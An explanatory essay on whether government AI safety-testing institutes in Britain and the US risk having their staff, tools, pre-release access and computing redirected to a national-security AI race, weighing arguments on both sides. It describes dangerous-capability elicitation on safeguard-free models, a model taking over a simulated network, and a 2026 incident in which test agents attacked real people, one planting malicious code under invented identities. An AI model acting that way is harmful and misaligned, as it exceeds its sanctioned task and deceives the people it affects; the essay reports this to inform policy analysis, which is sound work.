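# Does government AI expertise built for safety testing end up serving a national-security race?

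## What government AI testers do and what could be redirected

A government testing institute is a state body that examines frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, for dangerous abilities. Its main work is dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests how far a model could help with serious harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Britain and the United States set up such institutes in 2023, and several other countries have followed. The testers know how to make a model attack a computer network, often get models before the public does, and work closely with the security establishment, meaning the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and the officials who direct them. Some people fear that governments will use this expertise to compete with rival states. Others think that a security establishment that understands AI better will decide more carefully.

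### Why governments wanted their own testers

Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) based its case for an institute mostly on who held the relevant knowledge. Most tests of the strongest models took place inside the companies that built them, without a common standard, and outsiders could not verify the results. Some tests needed secret knowledge about weapons and attackers that only a government has. Ministers also needed to understand the technology to write sensible rules for it. The institute's mission was therefore to "minimise surprise". It would not regulate AI, decide on releases, or declare any model safe.

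Security was part of the institute's work from the start. Its founding paper put "dual-use capabilities" (those usable for protective or civilian ends and for attack) first among its testing priorities, and promised to draw on defence and intelligence expertise. Even earlier, in April 2023, the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* announced the institute's forerunner as a way to build "sovereign" AI capabilities and keep the country globally competitive, with safety as one aim among several. Seven months later, ministers turned the research team into the institute and left the job of strengthening Britain's own AI capabilities with policy officials in the parent department. Later ministers could reverse that split by another administrative decision.

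The British body took the name AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its American counterpart, in the Commerce Department, began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by October 2026 was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

### One evaluation from start to finish

The fullest public description of the process is the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024. Some details will have changed since, but later publications show the same basic steps.

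Government testers start work before they receive the model. They first work out how someone could use it to cause harm, including who the attacker is, what currently stops that person, and what help from a model would remove the obstacle. They then write the tests and draft the report, including the headline statements they expect to make, because a developer about to launch a product may leave them very little time.

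Pre-release access means that a developer lets the government use a model before others can. Testers ask for a "helpful only" version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. They also ask for the ability to switch other safeguards on and off and to train the model further on chosen tasks. In addition, they want to talk with the company's engineers and to have a guarantee that the company will not log the test questions.

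The testers then try to draw out the most the model can do, a process called elicitation, so that the test does not understate its abilities. A model may look harmless when it answers one plain question in a chat window, but not when it has a command line, several attempts and a program that feeds its errors back to it. According to the AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, such techniques can improve performance by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. To avoid overstating the model's abilities, the testers tune their methods on one set of tasks and measure performance on another.

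Testers start with the cheapest tests, automated question sets and computer tasks, which take a few days. If the results raise concerns, specialists spend a week or two on tailored attacks and a closer reading of the results. The most serious cases can take several weeks, as experts probe the model at length. The institute may also run an "uplift" study, which compares how well people do a task with the model and with existing tools such as internet search.

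An April 2026 cyber evaluation, for example, covered Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. No model could complete exercises at this level before April 2025. The institute had also built a simulated company network in which a full takeover requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

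These numbers come from a simulated network with no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but that the test could not show whether it could beat good defences.

The developer gets the findings before the model is released, in time to strengthen safeguards. Officials in Britain and allied governments also get them, and the public gets a selection, in this case with advice to organisations on basic security. Inside the institute, staff share information on a need-to-know basis, with named access lists and code names for companies and testing exercises.

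The US involves its security agencies more directly. Under agreements that the US testing centre signed in May 2026, evaluators from across government may take part and testing can happen in classified settings, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from the centre's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The centre also chairs a taskforce whose founding members included the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and ten national laboratories. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists "conventional military capabilities" among the taskforce's subjects.

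### Four assets and their other uses

**Specialist staff.** The AI Security Institute's *About* page reports more than 100 technical staff, many from leading AI companies, and names a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, as interim director. People who are good at elicitation, which means getting the most out of a model, would be useful to any agency that uses AI, including one that breaks into foreign networks. They could also advise the armed forces on which models to buy, or join a state-led effort to build one. There is demand for such people. A presidential memorandum of June 2026, summarised in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), creates a reserve of top outside AI experts for national security work. But many of the institute's staff could earn far more elsewhere, so a government that redeployed them against their wishes might lose them.

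**Test methods and data.** Some of this is already public, including Inspect, the British institute's free software for running evaluations. An army can download it without taking resources from anyone. The institute withholds more sensitive material, such as question sets, grading guides, and models of how a particular attacker would proceed. A simulated network that automatically scores each step of an attack can also help a buyer test offensive tools, or help a developer train a model by rewarding it for getting further.

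Test results can also show who is ahead. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* records that in July 2026 the British and American bodies jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber tasks. Defenders need this information, and so do officials who want to know how large the American lead is. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) makes assessing "the state of international AI competition" one of the American centre's formal tasks.

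**Pre-release access.** By May 2026 the US testing centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed. With such access, a government at least learns of its own industry's upcoming capabilities some weeks before its rivals do. It could also use the unrestricted models for its own operations.

An accident in July 2026 gives some sense of what such a model can do. The British institute ran a cyber test 122 times across seven models, with open internet access and the developers' cyber filters off. In ten runs, according to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. One tried to plant malicious code in a public software project and invented false identities to get it approved. A human maintainer refused the code, and the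 institute found no resulting harm. Nobody had directed that attack, so it is weak evidence of what a skilled operator could achieve with the same model.

Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, called for a voluntary scheme that would give the American security establishment early access to some AI models. Developers would give the government these models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, and the NSA's director decides which models qualify. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this period as time to probe models for "offensive and defensive cyber applications". The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), makes access subject to "use" requirements among other protections, but does not specify which uses they would forbid.

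**Computing power.** The British institute has priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion. A state could use the same processors to train its own models or to run large numbers of AI agents for an intelligence agency. Isambard-AI, the Bristol supercomputer in that public pool, also already serves companies that the government backs through its Sovereign AI fund, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. The testing institute probably matters less for computing power than for any other asset, because the government could give priority to another user. The US testing centre receives $10 million a year in total, which buys very little computing by the standards of frontier AI.

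The June 2026 memorandum also orders the rapid adoption of top models from several vendors and the construction of high-security computing facilities. Together with the expert reserve, these cover much of what a testing institute has. The American security establishment plainly wants these resources, but it is getting them by other means, which weakens any argument that it needs to take them from the testers.

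### Racing, redirection and four separate outcomes

Racing means speeding up AI development or deployment, or accepting more risk in it, to stay ahead of a rival state. Redirection means using people, tools, access or computers acquired for safety testing for another state purpose. Either can happen without the other. An institute engineer who moves to a hospital project has been redirected, but not to serve a race. Two countries can also race through their private companies while their government testers carry on as before. Securitisation is the process by which an issue comes to be treated as a matter of national security, with the secrecy and special powers that follow. It can make both racing and redirection easier.

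People who say that a testing body has been "captured" may mean any of four outcomes. The last involves a national AGI project, which is a state-led or state-directed effort to build AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work.

| Outcome | What would show it | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| The mission is renamed or narrowed | Research areas disappear from task lists and published work | A new name |
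| Findings become secret | Testing continues but publication stops | Confidential test questions |
| Staff or tools serve attack or military advantage | An order, transfer or budget line gives testers, test networks or pre-release models to a unit that plans or conducts operations | Joint work with a defence ministry; a test of attack skills |
| A national AGI project speeds up | A state-led project uses these assets and gets further, sooner, than it would have without them | Government purchases of AI; a public supercomputer |

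The first outcome often has domestic political causes. When Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the British institute, he said its work "won't change". But the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* also ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech and announced a partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory. A government can drop research on bias because it finds the subject unwelcome, without giving anything to its armed forces. The institute's old mission already included cyber and biological testing, which look like the military part of the new one.

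Secrecy also has several possible motives. In February 2024, techUK (2024), a British trade association, noted that the institute would keep details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation, and would publish only selected results. A test is worthless if the model has already seen the questions, and a detailed account of a biological test could help someone build a weapon. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the US testing centre has gone further and stopped publishing its research. Some of the critics in that report worry that officials will mute findings to please the technology industry, which is a separate concern from military use of the centre's work.

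Secrecy makes the third outcome harder to detect, because a transfer to an offensive unit would itself be classified. If a testing body stops publishing, that is weak evidence of military use, but the lack of any public sign of military use also becomes weaker evidence against it. A body could also publish every month while a few of its best people spend half their time with an offensive cyber unit.

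The last two outcomes can also happen separately. An intelligence agency could use a pre-release model to break into foreign networks even if its own country had no national AGI project. A national project could recruit safety testers to keep its own models under control, which might make the project both faster and safer.

The hardest tests to classify are those whose results are useful to both defenders and militaries. Finding that a model can take over a small company's network can help a defender decide what to fix or a military buyer decide what to order. The test's content doesn't show how the result was used, so classifying it requires finding out who received the result and what they did with it.

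## The case that safety expertise will be turned to racing

People who fear that governments will use AI safety expertise to race seldom set out the whole argument in one place. Their writings, taken together, suggest four premises:

1. The expertise is dual-use. Whatever helps a tester find a dangerous ability also helps someone who wants to build or use it.
2. Security agencies have more money, secrecy and political weight than civilian testers, so they win when the two want different things.
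3. Officials who see how powerful AI is will want it for their own country.
4. Officials can always point to a rival to justify the change.

If all four premises hold, a state that builds this expertise for safety will end up using it to race. Premises 1 and 2 describe one route to that outcome, a transfer of people, tools or access. Premise 3 describes another that needs no transfer, since an institute could share none of its tools and still help to start a race by sending ministers an alarming report. Rules that keep testers apart from the armed forces would not prevent this.

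### What the premises need in order to be true

Few people dispute that testing is dual-use to some degree. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international research agenda, counts some work on dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest, but warns that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities "could be sensitive to share". *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) rates evaluations and shared infrastructure as harder for rivals to cooperate on than verification methods or written protocols. But it also says that shared safety software is likely to add little to frontier capabilities, because so much similar software already exists. Premise 1 therefore holds only if the testers have something that a security agency lacks and would struggle to get elsewhere.

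Ways of working can also move between fields without anyone ordering a transfer. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on people working with swarms of robots in emergencies, gives the example of a flood-mapping system that later supports border surveillance. Safety testers' methods for describing an attacker or scoring a model's progress through a network could spread the same way.

*Some Comments on Recent AI Safety Developments* (2024), a post on the AI-risk forum LessWrong, compares AI to cryptography. Once civilian computing had spread, the National Security Agency kept its own advances secret while absorbing useful public work. The author calls this a one-way mirror and expects the same with AI, so that the best secret model will always be at least as capable as the best public one. The main methods for making a model behave well are value-neutral, because they work by making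 some responses more likely and others less likely. A military could therefore use them to train a model to be better at writing cyberweapons.

This argument supports worrying about secrecy but gives little reason to worry about testing institutes. If agencies can absorb published research and hire whom they like, they would lose little if a civilian institute closed. Premise 2 depends on an actual conflict in which the agencies want something the civilians hold and ministers side with the agencies.

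Early in Donald Trump's second term, Leicht objected in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* that the Pentagon showed no sign of a serious AI build-up: no major researchers, no huge purchase of processors, no broad contracts with companies. That objection was soon out of date. By August 2025, according to an update to the LessWrong post, the US military had signed deals with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's company xAI. Because these deals were with companies, they show that the military wants AI but not that it wants the government's safety testers.

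Securitisation theory helps to explain the agencies' political influence. According to *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, the process typically depends on a perceived threat to survival, a sense of urgency, and a willingness to bypass normal rules. The threat doesn't have to be real, as long as the people describing it persuade their audience. A report that a new model can take over a company network could create both the perceived threat and the urgency, whatever its writers intended, but officials would still have to decide to bypass the normal rules.

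Premise 3 requires that officials learn something from testers that they would not have learned anyway, and that they respond by wanting more of it. The first half is harder to believe when AI companies are already telling officials that AI matters, since officials then don't need to hear it from a testing institute. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how companies answered the US government's request for ideas for its AI Action Plan. Google wrote of a "global AI competition", and OpenAI urged a plan that would strengthen national security.

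The same paper supports premise 4. It argues that when policymakers equate leadership in AI with national security, they create "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation", because ordinary policy choices start to look like questions of survival. The premise requires only that officials believe a rival is racing, whether or not one is. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* criticises a congressional commission on these grounds, saying it called for a "Manhattan Project-like" AI programme in November 2024 on "threadbare evidence".

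The word "always" makes premise 4 too strong. Government testers can examine a rival's models and find that they lag behind, as they did with the Chinese model Kimi K3. An official could take that as a reason to relax or as a reason to press the advantage. Premise 4 holds without exception only if officials treat both good and bad news as reasons to speed up.

Even if all four premises are true, the expertise might make no difference to the pace of the race, because companies with far bigger budgets are already racing one another. Anyone arguing that testing institutes speed up the race has to show that it would be slower without them.

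### Khlaaf and Myers West on lowered military standards

The AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit and frequent critic of the AI industry, worries about AI's unreliability, not about safety experts knowing too much about powerful systems. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that armed forces will put AI into weapons and command systems despite its unreliability, because a loose idea of "safety" has displaced a strict one.

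Their model of the strict idea is Chauncey Starr, an American engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and then on commercial nuclear power, and helped found the mathematical analysis of risk. Starr distinguished risk tolerance, how much risk a society will bear, from a risk threshold, the level above which someone must act. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of one death a year for every 10,000 people, roughly the risk of routine living. He proposed a design target of one death a year for every 100 million people, about a hundredth of the minimal risk from natural hazards.

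Starr also cared about who chooses the number and how they count harm. On what he called the individual scale, disabling one person for a year is worse than disabling 365 people for a day each. The societal scale focuses on events that kill many people at once. He thought autocracies and military organisations leaned too heavily on the societal scale, to protect the regime, while democracies mixed the two. In a democracy, engineers estimate a risk and the public's representatives decide whether to accept it. Starr saw experts taking over that decision as a mark of an autocratic society.

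Starr had helped to develop the bomb dropped on Hiroshima and thought Truman was right to use it, yet he and his contemporaries set strict thresholds in the middle of a nuclear arms race. Khlaaf and Myers West therefore argue that competition with China is no excuse for dropping the thresholds now.

They then argue that governments have not agreed on how much risk from AI is acceptable, and that AI companies and the safety organisations around them have filled the gap with their own tests. These tests, they say, borrow terms from safety engineering but change their meaning. Military officials who recognise the terms may therefore assume that a model has met the standard those terms normally imply.

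Khlaaf and Myers West's main example is the "safety case". In engineering, this is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The evidence has to meet a threshold that someone else has already set. At the strictest of the standard "safety integrity levels", a protective function may fail no more than once in 10,000 times it is needed. Khlaaf and Myers West object that Google DeepMind's safety framework uses a safety case to produce a target, when the case should show that the system meets one. They also object to claims that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", which include no number and no clear definition of catastrophe.

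The paper makes the same criticism of general capability tests. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, not "vehicles" in general. A model's score on a set of puzzles is likewise very weak evidence of how it will behave when it helps a commander select targets. The paper's military example is Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to work out how to evaluate such models. The task force chose capability evaluation over traditional weapons testing, and its work ended with a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation".

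Only part of this criticism applies to government testing institutes. Khlaaf and Myers West direct it at "primarily industry labs", along with organisations focused on AI safety, and the AI Now Institute's summary likewise blames efforts led mainly by "industry technologists". They mention the British institute only briefly, as having taken a similar approach to Task Force Lima's. But that institute has said from the start that it does not declare models safe, so an official who treated its results as a certificate would be misusing them. In September 2026, in remarks to The Intercept that the AI Now Institute reproduces, Khlaaf was still objecting to companies reporting the risks of their own products. An independent state tester at least partly addresses that problem.

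The argument is relevant to the US testing centre. According to Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025), a paper on AI provisions in American defence legislation, the AI Action Plan calls for the centre to help refine the Pentagon's responsible-AI frameworks and help issue a standard for AI assurance in the intelligence agencies. The armed forces will learn more if the centre's staff add capability tests to ordinary weapons testing. But if the Pentagon accepts capability tests as a substitute for it, Khlaaf and Myers West's argument will hold for a state body as well as for companies.

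Military standards can also fall for reasons unrelated to the vocabulary of AI safety. In *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, Khlaaf herself points out that the Pentagon had halved its operational testing office. Officials who want to buy systems faster can employ fewer people to test them.

The paper's point about reliability has held up better than its doubts about what AI can do. It states flatly that the networks behind these models cannot solve tasks outside their training data, which is hard to maintain after Claude Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network. But a success rate of three in ten, though alarming to a defender, is far too low for an engineer who needs a component that fails less than once in 10,000 uses. Testing what a model can do at its best is therefore the wrong way to decide whether to rely on it.

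### AI Now's reading of the British renaming

When the British institute announced its new name and its partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory, Khlaaf (2025) wrote in a statement for AI Now that the partnership "heralds" a British turn towards using frontier AI in defence and national security. She noted that several large AI companies had just announced plans to bring their models into national security work. Such models have security weaknesses, and an adversary might extract sensitive data from them.

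Despite the statement's hostile opening, Khlaaf welcomed the signs that the institute might investigate these risks. She feared that it would do so superficially and declare the models safe before they were ready, and she wanted evaluation independent of industry partnerships. She was concerned that the testers' approval would make it easier for others to deploy unsafe models, but she did not accuse the testers themselves of building weapons.

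The partnership is weak evidence of a military turn. Defence expertise had been part of the institute's plans from the start, and a defence laboratory can obviously help the institute test whether models could assist with chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Khlaaf was also writing about an announcement, before anyone outside government could see what the partners would do. Confirming her reading would require evidence that institute staff were helping to select or approve models for military use, or that the defence ministry was citing the institute's tests to justify deploying one.

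Other critics objected to the renaming for reasons that don't depend on any gain for the defence ministry. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) called the change a "potentially dangerous narrowing of focus". Safety covers harm in general, including accidents and faults, while security usually implies an attacker. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that the change removed civil-society concerns from the institute's scope and left affected people with fewer ways to challenge its work.

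### The fear that warnings start races

Some of the people most worried about AI fear that their warnings have made things worse. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, explained how this could happen in *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* (2023), an essay on his blog Cold Takes. He imagines someone trying to persuade a friend that AI could soon be enormously powerful and that building it carelessly would be dangerous. The friend accepts the first point, which is easier to grasp, but misses the second, and so tries to make sure that the right people or countries build powerful AI first.

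Karnofsky described this as the "competition frame", which focuses on who will build powerful AI, prevailing over the "caution frame", which focuses on the risk that everyone will lose if it is built badly. He wrote that he had seen something like this happen in several significant cases but felt unable to give examples. He was especially worried about national security officials, whose culture he saw as obsessed with staying ahead of other countries and much less interested in dangers that threaten all countries.

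Without the examples, readers have to take the cases on trust. Karnofsky still judged, in a footnote, that the world would be worse if nobody had tried to raise awareness of AI risk. It might have had more time before dangerous AI arrived, but almost nobody would have been working on the problem.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made a more specific admission in November 2024, after the congressional commission called for an AI project modeled on the Manhattan Project. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, had argued for much greater national security involvement in AI. In the forum discussion *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024), Habryka attributed "a non-trivial fraction" of Aschenbrenner's influence to the AI safety community and its ideas. Another participant doubted that the community had argued for an arms race, since its consensus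 seemed to be against a great-power war. A third asked whether supporting export controls, as many people working on AI policy did, was really so different from joining an arms race.

That exchange was about essays and advocacy and didn't involve government testers, but the advocates have sometimes argued for testing in similar terms. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* recommends improving governments' ability to monitor AI capabilities, which it says is "likely to be appealing from a national security perspective". An institute that wins its budget with that argument may find it hard to object when the security agencies ask for something in return.

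Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, uses the atomic bomb as a precedent. The physicist Leó Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for six years because he saw the danger. In 1939, he and Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to start an atomic programme, fearing that Germany would get there first. In 1942, Germany decided against a full-scale effort. Belfield worries that AI-risk experts will likewise become convinced that a reckless rival might win, and call for a national "sprint" that would not have happened without their support. He estimates that a sprint taking the same share of American GDP as the Manhattan Project did at its peak would cost about $84 billion a year.

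He also warns experts about security clearances. People with access to secrets feel they know what is really going on, but they can't easily check secret estimates with outsiders, and they risk their careers by disputing them. This warning applies directly to government testers, many of whom work with classified information.

Readers of the post raised two good objections. One was that, given what the physicists knew in 1939, the risk of a Nazi monopoly on the bomb justified what they did. Belfield largely agreed, and put more weight on the failure to stop once the facts were clearer. The other was that he had chosen cases in which a government overestimated its rival, while governments also underestimate rivals. The United States, for example, expected the Soviet Union to take a decade to build a bomb, but it took four years. Belfield replied that he was offering a cautionary tale and had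 not tried to show which mistake was more common.

Biology has examples of warnings that backfired more directly. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, by Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), reports that Western countries' public renunciation of biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol inspired Japan's programme, because Japan concluded that those countries thought the weapons useful. American concern about bioterrorism later prompted al-Qaeda to start a programme too. These examples make premise 3 more plausible, but in both cases adversaries drew the wrong lesson, so they don't show how a government reacts to its own experts.

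Withholding results can also do harm. Lewis and colleagues describe researchers who thought in 2013 that they had found a botulinum toxin that no existing antitoxin could stop. They withheld its genetic sequence, which limited the number of groups that could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually examined the organism, their results contradicted the original finding about antitoxins. An AI testing institute that hid its most frightening results to avoid starting a race could likewise leave its mistakes uncorrected.

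Even the writers who make this argument tend to want governments to know more. Belfield's first piece of advice is to find out whether the rival is really racing. A month after his essay on warnings, Karnofsky published *How major governments can help with the most important century*. He said he was nervous about most ways governments could get involved in AI, because he thought governments were too drawn to competition and slow to drop rules and projects that no longer made sense. He advised them not to fund research into making AI more capable, but to hire and educate people who understood the risks, and to gather intelligence on other countries' AI, partly to avoid "premature and paranoid racing". He also suggested that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, fund work on keeping AI under control.

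Karnofsky's advice on messaging suggests how to tell which test results are likely to feed a race. He thought it risky to tell people only that AI is powerful or dangerous, and better to explain that it could harm the people who build it. Much of what government testers measure is how much models help with cyberattacks and weapons, and an official can easily read the results as a list of capabilities worth having. The British institute's July 2026 incident, in which agents attacked real people and organisations without instructions, is much harder to read that way. A minister who might want a model that can break into networks has a reason to hesitate after learning that one did so against its operators' wishes.

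## The case that informed security establishments show more restraint

Belfield and Karnofsky wanted governments to know more about AI despite their fears. Other writers go further and expect government expertise to make a race less likely or less reckless. Their case also rests on four premises:

1. Security agencies will act on AI whether or not they understand it.
2. Agencies that understand AI badly make dangerous mistakes. They overrate rivals, trust unreliable systems or panic in a crisis.
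3. Experts inside government can correct those mistakes before they do harm.
4. States can agree to limit AI only if they have people who can check that the others comply.

If the first three premises hold, a government with AI experts will act more cautiously than the same government without them. This compares informed armed forces with ones that use AI anyway but know less about it, so it doesn't require armed forces to be cautious by nature. The case weakens if keeping the experts out would also stop the armed forces from using AI. Premise 4 adds a kind of restraint that a country would find too risky to practise alone.

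### Agencies that will act anyway

Premise 1 has the best evidence behind it, including the US military's deals with AI companies. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025), an essay for the research nonprofit Forethought, put the Defense Department's share of federal AI contracts at 70–90%. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reported that adoption had sped up, though a handful of large agencies still accounted for most of it. Intelligence agencies and military cyber units need even less encouragement because, as Hendrycks and Khoja point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), their job is to watch rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it even when the stakes are low.

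A LessWrong discussion, *Would it be good or bad for the US military to get involved in AI risk?*, considers what might happen if security agencies worried about losing control of AI. The original poster had in mind offices such as the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which spends about $3 billion a year, mainly on nuclear risks, and the group that advises the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces. Officers who took the risk seriously might be more careful about their own AI research. They could also pay for far more safety research than anyone else, keep dangerous findings secret, and lend the subject some of the military's standing with the public. The poster thought fewer than ten people would need persuading on the merits.

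The same post listed ways this could go wrong. A clumsy presentation could turn officials against the subject for years, or the military could launch a large, expensive programme that achieved nothing. One participant still favoured more engagement, partly because the government might end up developing advanced AI itself. The other reason was that managing such AI would involve competition between states, protection of secrets and enforcement, which is security agencies' work. Another participant feared a powerful AI that did what a government wanted as much as one that nobody controlled.

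Security establishments that understand AI's dangers may still not show restraint, because research that makes AI obey its operators also makes it more useful to an army. An army could take the danger seriously, fund research to reduce it, and then move faster because it felt safer. Whether this counts as restraint depends on how much of the risk the research actually removed.

### What ignorance costs

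In 2021, two years before Britain and the United States set up their testing institutes, Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic argued in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* that governments should measure AI progress themselves. They proposed that governments test AI systems on sale, track research papers and standard benchmarks, and repeat the measurements often enough to notice changes. Otherwise, they predicted, companies would keep surprising policymakers, leading to "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking".

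Most of their examples were civilian, such as biased facial recognition and faked videos, but a surprise could easily lead to a hasty decision in a defence ministry too. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that defence planners are not ready to respond as quickly as AI's rate of change demands. Officials may also make opposite mistakes at the same time, treating AI as a war-winning weapon in one field while dismissing it in another, according to the foreword of a survey of security practitioners by Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*.

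Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to employ some of the experts directly, though outside researchers could do part of the work. In-house staff would choose measurements that suited policy decisions, and would "likely" bring unexpected benefits by advising other departments on fast-moving technology. Governments could also reuse the measuring tools for new purposes and would depend less on outsiders. People who fear a race could read these benefits as a description of how safety expertise gets redirected. The staff are valuable to the rest of government because they and their tools can move between uses, and the proposal doesn't limit what those uses are.

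The 2021 proposal, though, asked for less access to companies' models than today's institutes have. Whittlestone and Clark imagined governments testing what any customer could buy, and said they were not asking for privileged access to companies' intellectual property. Testers now receive unreleased models with the safeguards switched off. The argument that governments need to understand AI does not by itself justify that access. Supporters also have to argue that tests of public products come too late or miss the most dangerous abilities.

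Vaintrob's essay concerns government use of AI more than government testing of it, but it adds a reason to build expertise early. Agencies adopt AI slowly because they lack technical staff, buy through cumbersome procedures and run old computer systems. As they fall behind, the pressure to catch up grows, and a crisis can turn it into a rush. For example, foreign hackers might break into government networks and embarrass a president, who orders agencies to modernise at once. The agencies then skip tests and security checks to meet the deadline. By then a few companies may dominate the market, leaving the government less able to bargain, and AI systems are more powerful, so mistakes do more harm. An agency that had started earlier would have had time to hire people, try AI on less important tasks and learn where it fails.

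Vaintrob suggests preparing for a rush as well as trying to prevent one, for example by arranging for outside experts whom agencies could borrow in an emergency. A reader of *The AI Adoption Gap* on LessWrong objected that agencies would still have to approve, buy and learn to use whatever outsiders had prepared, which might take as long as building it themselves. This strengthens the case for permanent staff. Another reader thought that governments fail to regulate AI because they are unwilling to, and that officials who came to depend on AI would be even less willing. Vaintrob replied that governments need both competence and willingness. But her argument is about competence, and experts can do little if a minister understands the risk and accepts it.

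Vaintrob also admits that government adoption could feed a race. Other countries might see it as a threat and speed up their own, and government demand might attract more investment into AI. Since she wrote, the June 2026 presidential memorandum has ordered security agencies to adopt top models rapidly, so their rush may already have begun. If so, it matters more whether anyone tests the systems properly as agencies adopt them. The Pentagon's decision to halve its operational testing office makes outside testers more valuable, provided that officials have to listen to them.

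Premise 3 is weakest on that condition. An institute that sends a minister an accurate warning has done its part, but somebody with authority must then delay a purchase or cancel a project. Most of this literature explains why governments lack knowledge, and much less of it explains why they would act on that knowledge once they had it.

### Deterrence between AI projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a way for rival states to hold each other back without trusting each other. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. By superintelligence they mean AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Their argument runs as follows:

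1. One country gets close to superintelligence, most likely by handing AI research over to AI systems entirely. The later essay by Hendrycks and Khoja calls this an "intelligence recursion".
2. Rivals see a threat to their survival whether or not the project works. If it does, its owner could invent weapons that defeat even a nuclear-armed opponent. If the developers lose control, everyone is in danger.
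3. The rivals spy on the project and prepare to sabotage it. They can begin quietly, by spoiling a training run, and go on to open cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling. The last resort is a physical attack.
4. The leading country expects this, decides that a dash for dominance would fail, and holds back.

The three authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, states threaten to disable a project before it succeeds, rather than to punish an attack after it happens, as in nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja think states can carry out the threat. Frontier data centres cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, most AI companies have lax security, and the supply of advanced chips is easy to interrupt.

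Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rivals to threaten sabotage in any case. To make this less dangerous, they suggest that governments tell each other what would provoke an attack, build data centres far from cities, and accept inspections that can distinguish a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary commercial service. They reject a voluntary pause because nobody could verify it. Although they take rivalry for granted, they also reject a national bid for an AI monopoly because it would invite sabotage. Such a bid would closely resemble the "Manhattan Project" that the congressional commission wanted.

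In this argument, a country holds back because its rivals can see what it is doing and can stop it. Spies have to find the project, and technical experts have to judge whether it is dangerous. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubts that they can do this well enough. Counting chips and data centres misses advances in algorithms. Progress may come too suddenly for spies to notice, and the work is spread across many companies and places. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a nationwide cloud service, mistake this for a dash to superintelligence, and attack. It might also miss a real breakthrough. If each side fears that the other is about to strike, both have a reason to strike first.

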